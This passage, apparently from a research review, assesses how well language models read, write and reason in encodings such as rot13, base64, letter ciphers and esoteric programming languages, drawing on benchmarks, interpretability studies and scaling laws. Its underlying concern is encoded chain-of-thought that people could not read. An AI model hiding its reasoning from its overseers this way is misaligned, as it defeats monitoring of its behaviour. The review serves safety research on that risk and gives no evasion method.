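The same words take about two and a half times as many tokens in a Caesar cipher, so a fair comparison with a 200-token English chain is an enciphered chain of roughly 500 tokens:

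| Error rate per token | Error-free chains, 200 tokens | Error-free chains, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 55% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.03% | 94% | 86% |

The error rate falls by a factor of about three from one row to the next. If each such drop takes the same multiple of training compute, the model is improving at a steady pace. But the share of 500-token chains that come out right stays near zero for two rows, then climbs from 0.7% to 61% over the next two. Task accuracy can therefore jump suddenly even when the error rate falls smoothly, and a score near zero is weak evidence that a model is far from succeeding.

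*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) expresses the same arithmetic in terms of length. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the longest chain it completes without error half the time is about 0.69/(1 − p) tokens. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore lengthens the chain tenfold, from 69 tokens to 693.

The same calculation suggests that the gap in task success between encoded and plain text can close even if slips remain ten times as common in the encoding. Suppose both use 200 tokens. At error rates of 1% per token in the encoding and 0.1% in plain text, the success rates differ by almost 70 points. At 0.01% and 0.001%, they are 98.0% and 99.8%, which is within a 5-point margin for parity. On this simple model, a language model could always predict rot13 less well than English and still reach parity on a given set of tasks.

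Real chains depart from pⁿ partly because one error makes the next more likely. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Sinha and colleagues showing that models condition on their own mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) attributes many failures on long puzzles to errors in carrying out simple steps and the model's inability to recover from them, rather than to poor planning.

Other departures help, probably more. Many slips do no harm. Fang and Marks found that their rot13 model often misspelled names, writing the equivalent of "clarisa bart" for Clara Barton or "oregn" for Oregon, but that these typos didn't seem to affect its accuracy. If only one slip in ten ruins the chain, 99% accuracy per token has the same effect as 99.9% would if every slip did, and 82% of the 200-token chains succeed instead of 13%.

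How much text one error damages depends on the encoding's structure. A wrong letter in rot13 affects only that letter, which a reader can usually infer from the rest of the word. Leaving out one base64 character shifts every six-bit group that follows, so a mechanical decoder would turn the rest of the text into gibberish. A model might recover the correct grouping, but it would have to notice the missing character.

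Models can also check their work. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* describes a model computing MD5, a function that turns any text into a 128-bit fingerprint, over 196 steps. A mistake in a single bit ruins the result. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers had the model repeat each small operation and took the most common answer. With 99% accuracy per step, 196 unchecked steps would all be correct 14% of the time. A majority vote among three independent attempts at each step would raise that to about 94%. This setup relies on software to organise the work. A model writing one continuous chain in rot13 lacks that software, but it can still restate a result or work it out twice, as reasoning models often do in English.

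A model can write encoded text accurately even when it assigns that text a low probability, so its loss on the text is an unreliable guide to p. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recorded the loss per token on worked solutions to several kinds of puzzle. Cipher solutions had the highest average loss, 6.3, compared with 2.1 to 3.2 for simple look-up and fitting tasks, but after training the model solved the cipher puzzles with about 99% accuracy. The high-loss tokens were rare words that the answers required, and a model can write a rare word correctly once it has worked out that the word comes next.

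### Is encoding a cheap last step?

All three difficulties would be modest if a model reasoned in a form that doesn't depend on language and converted the result only at the end. Research on multilingual models offers some support for this. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues reported that the middle layers of Llama models leaned towards English even when the text was in another language, which suggested that English served as an internal pivot. Other studies found structures shared by all languages. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) favors a shared space. It describes meanings merging in the middle layers into representations that belong to no particular language, and attributes this to the design of language models, not merely to the dominance of English in their training data.

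Several experiments suggest that multilingual models share some mechanisms across languages. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) identified neurons that are active across many languages and compared the damage from switching them off with the damage from switching off language-specific neurons. The researchers interpret some of the shared neurons as supporting abstract processing, partly as a hypothesis. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found a mechanism for a grammatical pattern in one language and tested whether the same intervention worked in others. Across four models and 15 languages, the models reused shared mechanisms, and transfer was strongest between languages with similar structure.

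If languages share the middle layers, language-specific processing should happen in the first and last layers, and it largely does. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes recent studies proposing that the model maps the input language into shared concepts, works on those, and maps the result into the output language. *What, Where, and How* (2026) summarises work in which neurons specific to one language were concentrated in the first and last layers. Researchers can also make a model answer in a different language by intervening on features in the late layers, whatever the language of the prompt. This is close to what we would expect if converting the result into the output language were a final step that takes little computation.

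The closest evidence for ciphers comes from the rot13 model. The concept under discussion, such as Sally Ride, was easiest to detect around layer 20 of the model's 80 layers. The English word it was about to encode was clearest around layer 58, which left about 22 layers to convert the word to rot13. To teach the model rot13, Fang and Marks made only small additions to its existing layers and didn't change the parts that convert tokens to activations and back.

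The layer-58 result should be interpreted cautiously because the logit lens favours English. It can show only tokens in the vocabulary, which has whole entries for common English words but mostly fragments for rot13. Fang and Marks's separate concept detectors avoid that bias, but they show only which person or state the text is about, not whether the model reasons in English. The rot13 model got 72% of its 50 questions right, but without a plain-text score on the same questions, we can't tell how much the encoding reduced its accuracy.

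Models can also pick up a simple substitution without any training. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced certain words in a set of examples with other words, either consistently or at random. When the replacement was consistent, the models' internal predictions came to favour the substitute over the original word, which suggests they had begun to work out the cipher. However, whole-word swaps are much easier for a model to work out than letter ciphers, because every substitute is already a familiar token.

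*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that models still make more errors in languages other than English, which is the strongest reason to doubt that conversion is easy. If the reasoning is shared across languages, much of that loss presumably arises when the model converts the input or output. A cipher may be easier than a foreign language in one respect, since rot13 keeps English grammar and word order and changes only the spelling. But models have had billions of words of natural-language text from which to learn the conversion, and very little text in cipher.

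The two accounts predict different mistakes. If encoding is a separate last step, a model should misspell words about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, and its reasoning should otherwise be as good as in English. If encoding uses layers that reasoning needs, the extra mistakes should be wrong reasoning steps, and they should be most common where each step is hardest. The rot13 model's harmless typos fit the first account, but its questions were too easy to test the second. For base64, even a separate last step would include choosing among the three spellings of each word.

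## Do larger models handle encoded text better?

Larger models usually do better on tests with encoded text, but they also tend to be newer and trained differently, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from size. The tests reviewed here measure how well models convert text to and from a code, or how well they solve puzzles about disguised words. None of them requires a model to write its own chain of thought in a code. Encoded reasoning needs the abilities they measure, but a model could have all of those abilities and still reason badly in base64.

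### Converting text to and from base64

*Base64Bench*, a small project from October 2025, measures how well models encode and decode strings. The models have no tools and write only the converted string, with no reasoning. The test uses 1,700 strings, 50 each of 34 types, from common words and web addresses to long runs of random characters. Each model encodes and decodes every string, giving 3,400 answers per model.

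The score is based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the answer into the correct string. Similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the correct string's length. If the correct string is "seven" and a model's answer decodes to "sevem", the similarity is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. An attempted encoding that software cannot decode scores zero. Accuracy is the share of answers that reach a chosen similarity.

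Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a perfect answer 75.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7%, and GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, 65.8%. At a threshold of 0.95, which allows six wrong characters in a string of 130, the success rates of the two Claude models rose to 91.6% and 89.7%, so about two thirds of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's imperfect answers met the lower threshold.

Smaller models mostly scored lower. A model with 8 billion parameters was almost useless at handling encoded text, and the ability began to appear at around 17 billion.

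A model could pass the easy items from memory, since the base64 for "Hello World" is common on the web. Long random strings are a better test because they almost certainly never appeared in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly encoded 42% and decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters, which suggests that it had learned something like the algorithm. The smallest models could handle some common words and technical phrases but not random text, as one would expect if they relied on memory.

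The random strings don't show whether a model applies the base64 algorithm or recalls memorised fragments, though. Each base64 character depends on at most two neighbouring characters of the original, so a model that had memorised a few thousand short fragments could also encode text it had never seen. The distinction may not matter much for encoded reasoning, because either method would work on new sentences.

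Length is a bigger obstacle. If errors are independent, encoding 42% of 130-character strings perfectly implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per character. At that rate, a model would encode only one 800-character string in 200 perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded one string of about that length, and no model encoded any of the longer ones. Since 800 characters is about 140 English words, nearly every base64 chain of ordinary length would contain an error at this rate. However, ordinary words should be easier to encode than random characters, and all but the smallest models encoded common words well.

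Most models were better at decoding than at encoding, by a wide margin for GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Encoded reasoning needs both, so tests of decoding alone probably overstate how well such models can reason in encoded text. One commenter on the project noticed that models make many more spelling mistakes than usual when they write in base64, but that a dropped or added character barely affects how well a model reads the text. If that holds up, reasoning in base64 is less fragile than the encoding's structure suggests.

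The best models don't rank in order of release date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out before Sonnet 4, and both came out before GPT-5. The 2.2-point gap between the two Claude models is about twice the standard error if the answers are independent, so it may be partly chance. Sonnet 4 was also the better encoder. But the 8-to-10-point gap between the Claude models and GPT-5 is much too large to be chance.

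The ranking leaves out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which refused the task or set off safety filters too often to get a score, even though the project's author had altered the strings to look less like real passwords and keys. The author suspected these models would have done best. Without them, the test cannot show whether Anthropic's largest models of the time were better at base64 than its mid-sized ones.

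### Working out a cipher from examples

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests decoding when the model also has to discover the encoding rule. Its 2,358 problems come from enciphering 262 short texts, such as a sentence giving someone's name and passport number, in nine ways. The model sees three plain texts with their enciphered versions, then decodes a new one. Only an exact match counts as correct.

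The table shows scores for 9 of the 16 models in the main results. Atbash swaps *a* with *z*, *b* with *y* and so on.

| Model | Type | Rot13 | Atbash | Reversed text | All nine ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | chat | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | chat | 3.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | chat | 38.2% | 3.1% | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 32.4% | 14.9% | 28.5% | 9.9% |
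| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat | 83.2% | 75.2% | 63.9% | 45.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | reasoning | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 46.2% | 68.3% | 5.2% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 73.3% | 58.8% | 10.7% | 25.9% |
| o1 | reasoning | 59.9% | 79.0% | 14.9% | 40.6% |

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, averaged 20.2% across the nine ciphers. The 11 chat models averaged 8.3%, or 4.6% without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat every reasoning model. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, solved almost nothing.

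Li and colleagues write that reasoning models do better on all the ciphers, but their results for reversed text contradict this. DeepSeek-V3 decoded 28.5% of the reversed texts and DeepSeek-R1 only 10.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better than its "thinking" version, by 29.4% to 22.9%. Li and colleagues suggest elsewhere that reasoning models sometimes overanalyse simple problems, which would explain these results.

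Rot13 and Atbash both swap letters by a fixed rule, but rot13 is much more common online. GPT-4o solved 12 times as many problems in rot13 as in Atbash, so it seems to have relied on familiarity with rot13. o1 and o1-mini did better on Atbash, which suggests that they worked out the rule. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* similarly found that o4-mini, a small reasoning model, decrypted much better than the larger GPT-4o, particularly in Atbash, though o4-mini still trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

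Longer texts lowered most scores, but by less than they would have if every character carried the same independent risk of error. DeepSeek-R1 decoded 32.3% of the shorter texts, which averaged 70 characters, and 20.9% of the longer ones, which averaged 182. With independent errors, its score on the longer texts would have been about 5%. Length made almost no difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which decoded 48.7% of the shorter texts and 47.9% of the longer ones. Its success must have depended mainly on whether it had worked out the cipher, with few errors after that.

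Some of the apparent decoding was guesswork, because models often decoded part of a text and filled in the rest from context, sometimes with a synonym of the right word. When Li and colleagues added noise to 40 predictable texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1% and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%. Scores also dropped when the cipher covered digits as well as letters. Guessing from context would help a model reread its own enciphered sentences, but a model cannot recover a garbled number this way.

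Li and colleagues also tested the models with a hint that named the cipher. This condition is the closest to encoded reasoning, because a model that reasons in rot13 does not have to work out which cipher it is using. The hint raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 31.8 points and o1-mini's by 14.5, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 5.3. The main results therefore understate how well the reasoning models could decode a known cipher, and they probably exaggerate Claude's lead.

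At the opposite extreme, the model knows neither the cipher's rule nor the underlying language. In *Rashid* (2026), a model told to undo such a cipher failed completely, usually guessing English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. This task is codebreaking, which normally requires counting letters over a large amount of text, so failing at it is very little evidence about how well a model reasons in a cipher it knows.

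### Solving puzzles in a disguised spelling

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning about encoded material with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to infer the grammar and translate new phrases. Khouja and colleagues respelled the unfamiliar language in up to six ways per problem by swapping its letters, and left the English unchanged. The original and respelled versions together contain 6,995 questions.

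The swaps had to keep each puzzle solvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the vowel before it. A random swap would hide that pattern, so experts wrote rules for each problem that set which letters could be swapped.

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, and GPT-5 had the highest score on the respelled problems, 48%. Longer reasoning helped a lot, with no change in model size. On the respelled problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with its thinking mode on and 30% with it off, and o3-mini scored 31% at high effort and 13% at low effort. At low effort, o3-mini also left 1,208 questions unanswered, many because it ran out of tokens, but excluding those questions did not change its rank.

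Khouja and colleagues also gave four models five harder problems from 2025 that nobody had yet published online:

| Model | Original spelling | Disguised spelling | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 10% | 8% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% | 56% |

The two reasoning models kept more of their scores than the two general-purpose models. Five problems are too few to rely on, but a second comparison gave a similar result. On six easy problems that Khouja and colleagues also gave to 172 people, the models lost 8.6 points on average, while the reasoning models lost 5.8, about as much as the people did. These results are the closest these tests come to showing a gap that narrows as models improve, and the narrowing appears to come from training for reasoning rather than from size.

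The drop after respelling probably overstates how much strange text itself hurts performance, because respelling also stops models from using what they already know of the language. A model that knows some Finnish can translate Finnish without working out the grammar. When Khouja and colleagues deleted the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling but only 2% in the respelled version. Some of the largest drops were in widely spoken languages, with losses of 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one. A model reasoning in rot13 would still know the underlying language, English, so it would not lose this advantage in the same way.

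Khouja and colleagues also checked whether poor tokenization explained the drop. When they split the unfamiliar language into single characters, the multilingual model Aya-23-35B scored 3.5% on disguised problems, down from 5.0%. Inserting dashes between the letters didn't help either. Poor tokenization is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although a model that solves so few problems is a weak test of this.

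Encoding a question can lower models' scores even when every word is spelled normally. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrote questions in logically equivalent forms, for instance by replacing the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Average scores fell by 41% to 49% in tests that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The words are all familiar and easy to tokenise, so the loss must come from the extra step of working out what they stand for, or from the question's unfamiliar form.

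All of these scores come from models that are now well behind the best, and the evidence reviewed here includes no 2026 results for current models on the base64, cipher or disguised-spelling tests. *The IOL-AI Challenge* gives some idea of how much linguistic reasoning has improved. It used the unseen problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and members of the contest's official jury graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal, whereas GPT-5 had scored only 31% on the hardest disguised problems from the UK contest. The international problems had no added disguise, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the older scores would be a poor starting point for a forecast.

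The same challenge also had a competition that limited systems to 30 minutes on one modest processor. The two systems that the jury graded from this competition scored in the range of the bottom 5% of human contestants. The limit restricts both model size and reasoning time, so the contrast with Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Why released models don't isolate the effect of size

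A larger model from the same company usually also has different training data, a later training method and sometimes a new tokenizer. Pairs of models from the cipher test at least show how much scores can move when one of these differences dominates:

| Pair | Main known difference | Average over nine ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o (August 2024) | size | 1.0% and 8.8% |
| o1-mini and o1 | size | 20.1% and 40.6% |
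| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning training | 9.9% and 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | reasoning training | 8.7% and 13.5% |
| GPT-4o of August and November 2024 | later version | 8.8% and 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | later version | 0.4% and 0.4% |

The first two pairs are the best evidence here that size helps, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models or what they trained on. We know only that the "mini" models are smaller and cheaper. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same base model and have the same number of parameters, yet their scores differ by 16 points. In a plot of score against size, that difference would appear as unexplained scatter, or as an effect of size if the reasoning models happened to be the larger ones.

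The two versions of GPT-4o show that a company can make a model worse at ciphers without meaning to. Most of the drop came from reversed text and from rot13, on which the score fell from 38.2% to 26.5%. Companies have little reason to check such skills when they update a model.

Which company made a model can also matter more than its size. In *Base64Bench*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, inexpensive model, could encode harder types of string than any model from another company, including GPT-5. Anthropic may have trained its models on more base64, or on text better suited to learning the skill.

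Very small models have the same problem. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested whether models can carry out compression algorithms and reverse them. Llama-3.2-1B produced no exact answers with any of four algorithms. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 2.8% of encodings exactly right with the simplest algorithm, which replaces a run of repeated characters with a count. The second model is 50% larger, but it also comes from a different company and had trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Any of these differences could explain its small lead.

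A simple formula shows why adding more released models to the comparison doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the score S depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

S = a + b·log₁₀ N + c·log₁₀ D

If developers always increase data in proportion to parameters, then log D equals log N plus a constant, and the formula reduces to

S = a′ + (b + c)·log₁₀ N

We can estimate only the sum b + c, however many models we test. Suppose b, the gain from more parameters, is 4 points and c, the gain from more training text, is 6. Scores then rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in size, and all 10 appear to come from size. But if developers run short of new text and increase only the parameters, the next tenfold increase adds 4 points. The effect of training methods is even harder to separate from that of size, because methods improve over the same years and have no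 obvious unit of measurement.

Separating b from c requires one set of models that vary in size with the data fixed, and another that vary in data with the size fixed. Held and colleagues trained such models for English dialects and found that size changed the gaps, while extra data hardly did. The evidence reviewed here includes no such models for ciphers or base64, even within a single published family.

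Scores near zero would be a problem for such a series. Four open chat models with 70 billion parameters or more solved fewer than 1% of the cipher problems, so a set of small models would mostly score zero and show no trend. Testers could make the task easier by telling the models which cipher they face. They could also record similarity alongside exact matches, since a model can improve a lot, from 50% to 90% of characters correct, without yet decoding a whole sentence perfectly.

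## How much does training data in an encoding matter?

Comparing shift ciphers comes close to a natural experiment on how much an encoding's frequency in training data matters. Rot12 and rot13 use the same algorithm and take about the same effort to decode by hand, but rot13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text. If a model decodes rot13 well and rot12 badly, the most likely reason is that it was trained on more rot13.

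### Shift ciphers from GPT-4 to o3-mini

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found this pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had real success only with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones online. GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot13 sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Given the same sentence in rot12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". With rot13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21%.

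*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) extended the test to all 25 shifts, using seven-letter words. Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. When it wrote out the decoding letter by letter, it averaged 32%. Accuracy fell as the shift approached 13 from either side, which is expected if the model counted through the alphabet in the shorter direction and sometimes miscounted. But accuracy jumped at 13 itself, even though that shift requires the most counting. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

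GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could carry out the procedure. Its accuracy with letters also depended on the answer, rising from 26% for nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw" to 70% for common words such as "shrines". A model reasoning in a cipher would probably also be less accurate with unusual names, even if the cipher was common.

Training for reasoning closed much of the accuracy gap between common and rare shifts. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1. It scored about the same on rot12 as on rot13 when the hidden text was ordinary, but worse on rot12 when the text was less predictable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more tokens on rot12, so it was making up for unfamiliarity by reasoning for longer.

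*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) ran the seven-letter test on somewhat newer models, using only the most probable words. The last column shows scores when the model first wrote itself general instructions based on three undecoded examples.

| Model | Average over 25 shifts | With its own instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% | 61.4% |
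| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 98.4% | 98.4% |

o3-mini's average of 98.4% leaves almost no room for an effect of prevalence. Even if it got every rot13 word right, it must have averaged at least 98.3% on the other 24 shifts. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the test is probably too easy to be informative about the best current models.

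Size made a large difference among the Llama 3.1 models. The tests of base64 and unknown ciphers had no such comparison within one family. But GPT-4o mini scored nearly as well as GPT-4o, so a small model can also learn the skill. For the largest model in each family, the written instructions helped most at rare shifts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instructions reminded the model to wrap around at the end of the alphabet. If so, part of the disadvantage of rare shifts came from mistakes that a better prompt could prevent.

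These results are less encouraging for encoded reasoning than they look, because the models used plain-text steps to decode. A model reasoning in rot12 can't work out each letter in English first, because then it would be reasoning in English. It needs to read and write the cipher fluently, and GPT-4 could hardly read the rare shifts without written steps. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the same problem with encoding. GPT-4o decoded a message correctly when it listed every letter mapping. But when asked to encode a message with a shift of 6, it skipped the mappings and wrote "muut jkkjy hxotm puze", which decodes to "goon deeds bring joty", presumably a garbled "good deeds bring joy".

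### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

Programming languages allow a harder test, in which the model has to solve a problem and express the solution in an unfamiliar form. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems in esoteric languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes. These include Brainfuck, which has eight commands, Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages.

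An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* compared scores of 85% to 95% on standard code tests with scores of 0% to 11% in languages with 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python. Outsiders can't check how much of each language is in the training data of commercial models. The revised paper instead counts public GitHub repositories. Python has 684,596 repositories, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as the Shakespeare programming language.

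The table shows results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. The last column comes from a follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*.

| Language | Repositories | Documentation only | Up to five rounds of feedback | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
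| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Repository counts are a poor predictor of which esoteric language is hardest. GPT-5.4 did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer repositories than Brainfuck, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has more than Befunge-98. Sharma and Chopra describe Whitespace as scarcer than Befunge-98, which contradicts their own counts. The languages are also difficult by design, so some of the drop in performance from Python would remain even if they were common. Shift ciphers are a cleaner test of prevalence because the algorithm is the same for every shift.

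In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts failed before the program could start, usually because the code broke the language's rules. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% failed this way, and the most common failure was a valid program that gave the wrong output. If encodings behave similarly, a model may learn to write legible text in a cipher before it learns to reason correctly in it, and a test that records only final answers would miss the first stage.

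Three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Feedback from the interpreter, the program that runs the code, helped more. GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 2.5% to 11.2% when it could see the actual output and try again for up to five rounds. Adding a second model to comment on the errors brought no further gain.

The follow-up in June 2026 gave the models a workspace where they could save files and run code as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across four languages and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, although both are now behind the best models. GPT-5.4 had scored close to zero in the same languages without these tools, so the problems were solvable despite the shortage of training data.

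On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. This let them use named variables instead of keeping track of memory cells. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed, then generated 24,500 bytes with Python and passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. The ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare.

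The generator strategy resembles reasoning in English and converting the result mechanically. Encoded reasoning is more like writing Brainfuck by hand, and usually harder, since the model has no interpreter to check for garbled lines in the middle of a chain of thought. Even without generators, though, testing and practice made up for part of the missing training data, since 29 out of 80 is still a big improvement on the 2 that GPT-5.4 solved from documentation alone.

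Weaker models gained little from written advice to build a generator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, but 64 when it also got a library of working Python tools. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. This suggests that explaining base64 in the prompt may do little for a model that can't already convert it.

### How much can a model learn from the prompt?

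If a model could learn any encoding from a few examples in its prompt, the amount of training data in that encoding would hardly matter. *ICL CIPHERS* measured how much models learn this way by swapping words either consistently or at random. A model can learn only the consistent swaps, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions reflects learning from the prompt.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the consistent code was worth this many percentage points:

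| Task | Vocabulary swapped | 5 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (positive or negative) | 60% | 4.7 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 50% | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Choosing the best ending for a text | 30% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The model learned only a little from the examples. More examples helped it judge reviews, where recognising a few words such as "love" may be enough, but didn't help on the other two tasks, which depend more on how the words fit together. The researchers chose examples that contained the swapped words from the test question wherever possible, so a random selection would probably have taught the model less.

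The gap between consistent and random codes was no larger for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B model. The larger model scored higher on both versions, so it was better at the task but apparently no better at learning the code. This is evidence against scale alone letting models pick up new encodings from the prompt. However, the test covered only two sizes of a 2024 model, and both chose answers without written reasoning.

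Prompt examples seem to work better when the new form is close to one the model knows. Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which examples raised scores from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a compact language derived from Python. Rot13 keeps English grammar and word order, so it may be more like Pyth than Brainfuck in this respect. But a worked example did not help the open models that Fang and Marks prompted to reason in rot13.

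### How much does plain text help?

A model that has read trillions of words of English doesn't start from nothing when it meets an encoding of English. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured a similar benefit for Python. They trained some models on Python alone. They trained others on English text first and then fine-tuned them on Python, meaning that they trained them further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The effective data transferred is the extra Python that a model trained on Python alone would have needed to predict Python equally well:

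D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those for vocabulary and position. For English to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the data term is 300,000^0.18 ≈ 9.7 and the size term is 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 774. Multiplying these together and then by 19,000 gives about 142 million characters. Pre-training on English therefore helped as much as adding that amount of Python, about 475 times the fine-tuning data. Using the measured curves, Hernandez and colleagues estimate a multiplier closer to 1,000 at this point, so the formula can be off by a factor of two even on the data it was fitted to.

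Model size matters more than data in this formula. Ten times as many parameters multiplies transfer by 2.4 (10^0.38), while ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies it by only 1.5 (10^0.18). If ciphers follow the same pattern, larger models will need less text in a cipher to reach a given level, and the disadvantage of rare encodings will shrink with scale. That agrees with Held and colleagues' results for English dialects.

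Transfer also depends on what the model was trained on earlier. When half of the earlier training text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the 40-million-parameter example, these values make the transfer almost four times as large. Even so, Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training on Python was much better than training on other languages. By analogy, training on rot5 would help with rot13, but probably much less than training on rot13 itself.

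Hernandez and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a small amount of Python to English training data. Without fine-tuning, the larger models trained only on English predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. When that much real Python was added to the English, the effective amount rose 4.5 times, whereas it would have doubled if the two sources simply added up. Each added character was therefore worth about three and a half. A small amount of encoded text in a large training set could similarly be worth more than its size suggests.

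The formula applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define scarce as at most a tenth of the data the model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. When Python data was plentiful, their small models did worse if they had first been pretrained on English. The formula's constants are specific to Python, and base64 may be further from English than Python is, since Python code contains English comments and names.

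*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that includes the amount of earlier reading:

L = (G + A·p^(−α))·f^(−β) + E

Here L is the loss, p is the number of pre-training tokens plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. As p grows, the A term shrinks towards zero but G remains. Pre-training on more English can therefore multiply the value of the fine-tuning data by at most ((G + A)/G)^(1/β). For example, if G = 1, A = 3 and β = 0.5, the limit is 16. If G is large for a cipher, no amount of English pre-training will make up for a lack of text in that cipher.

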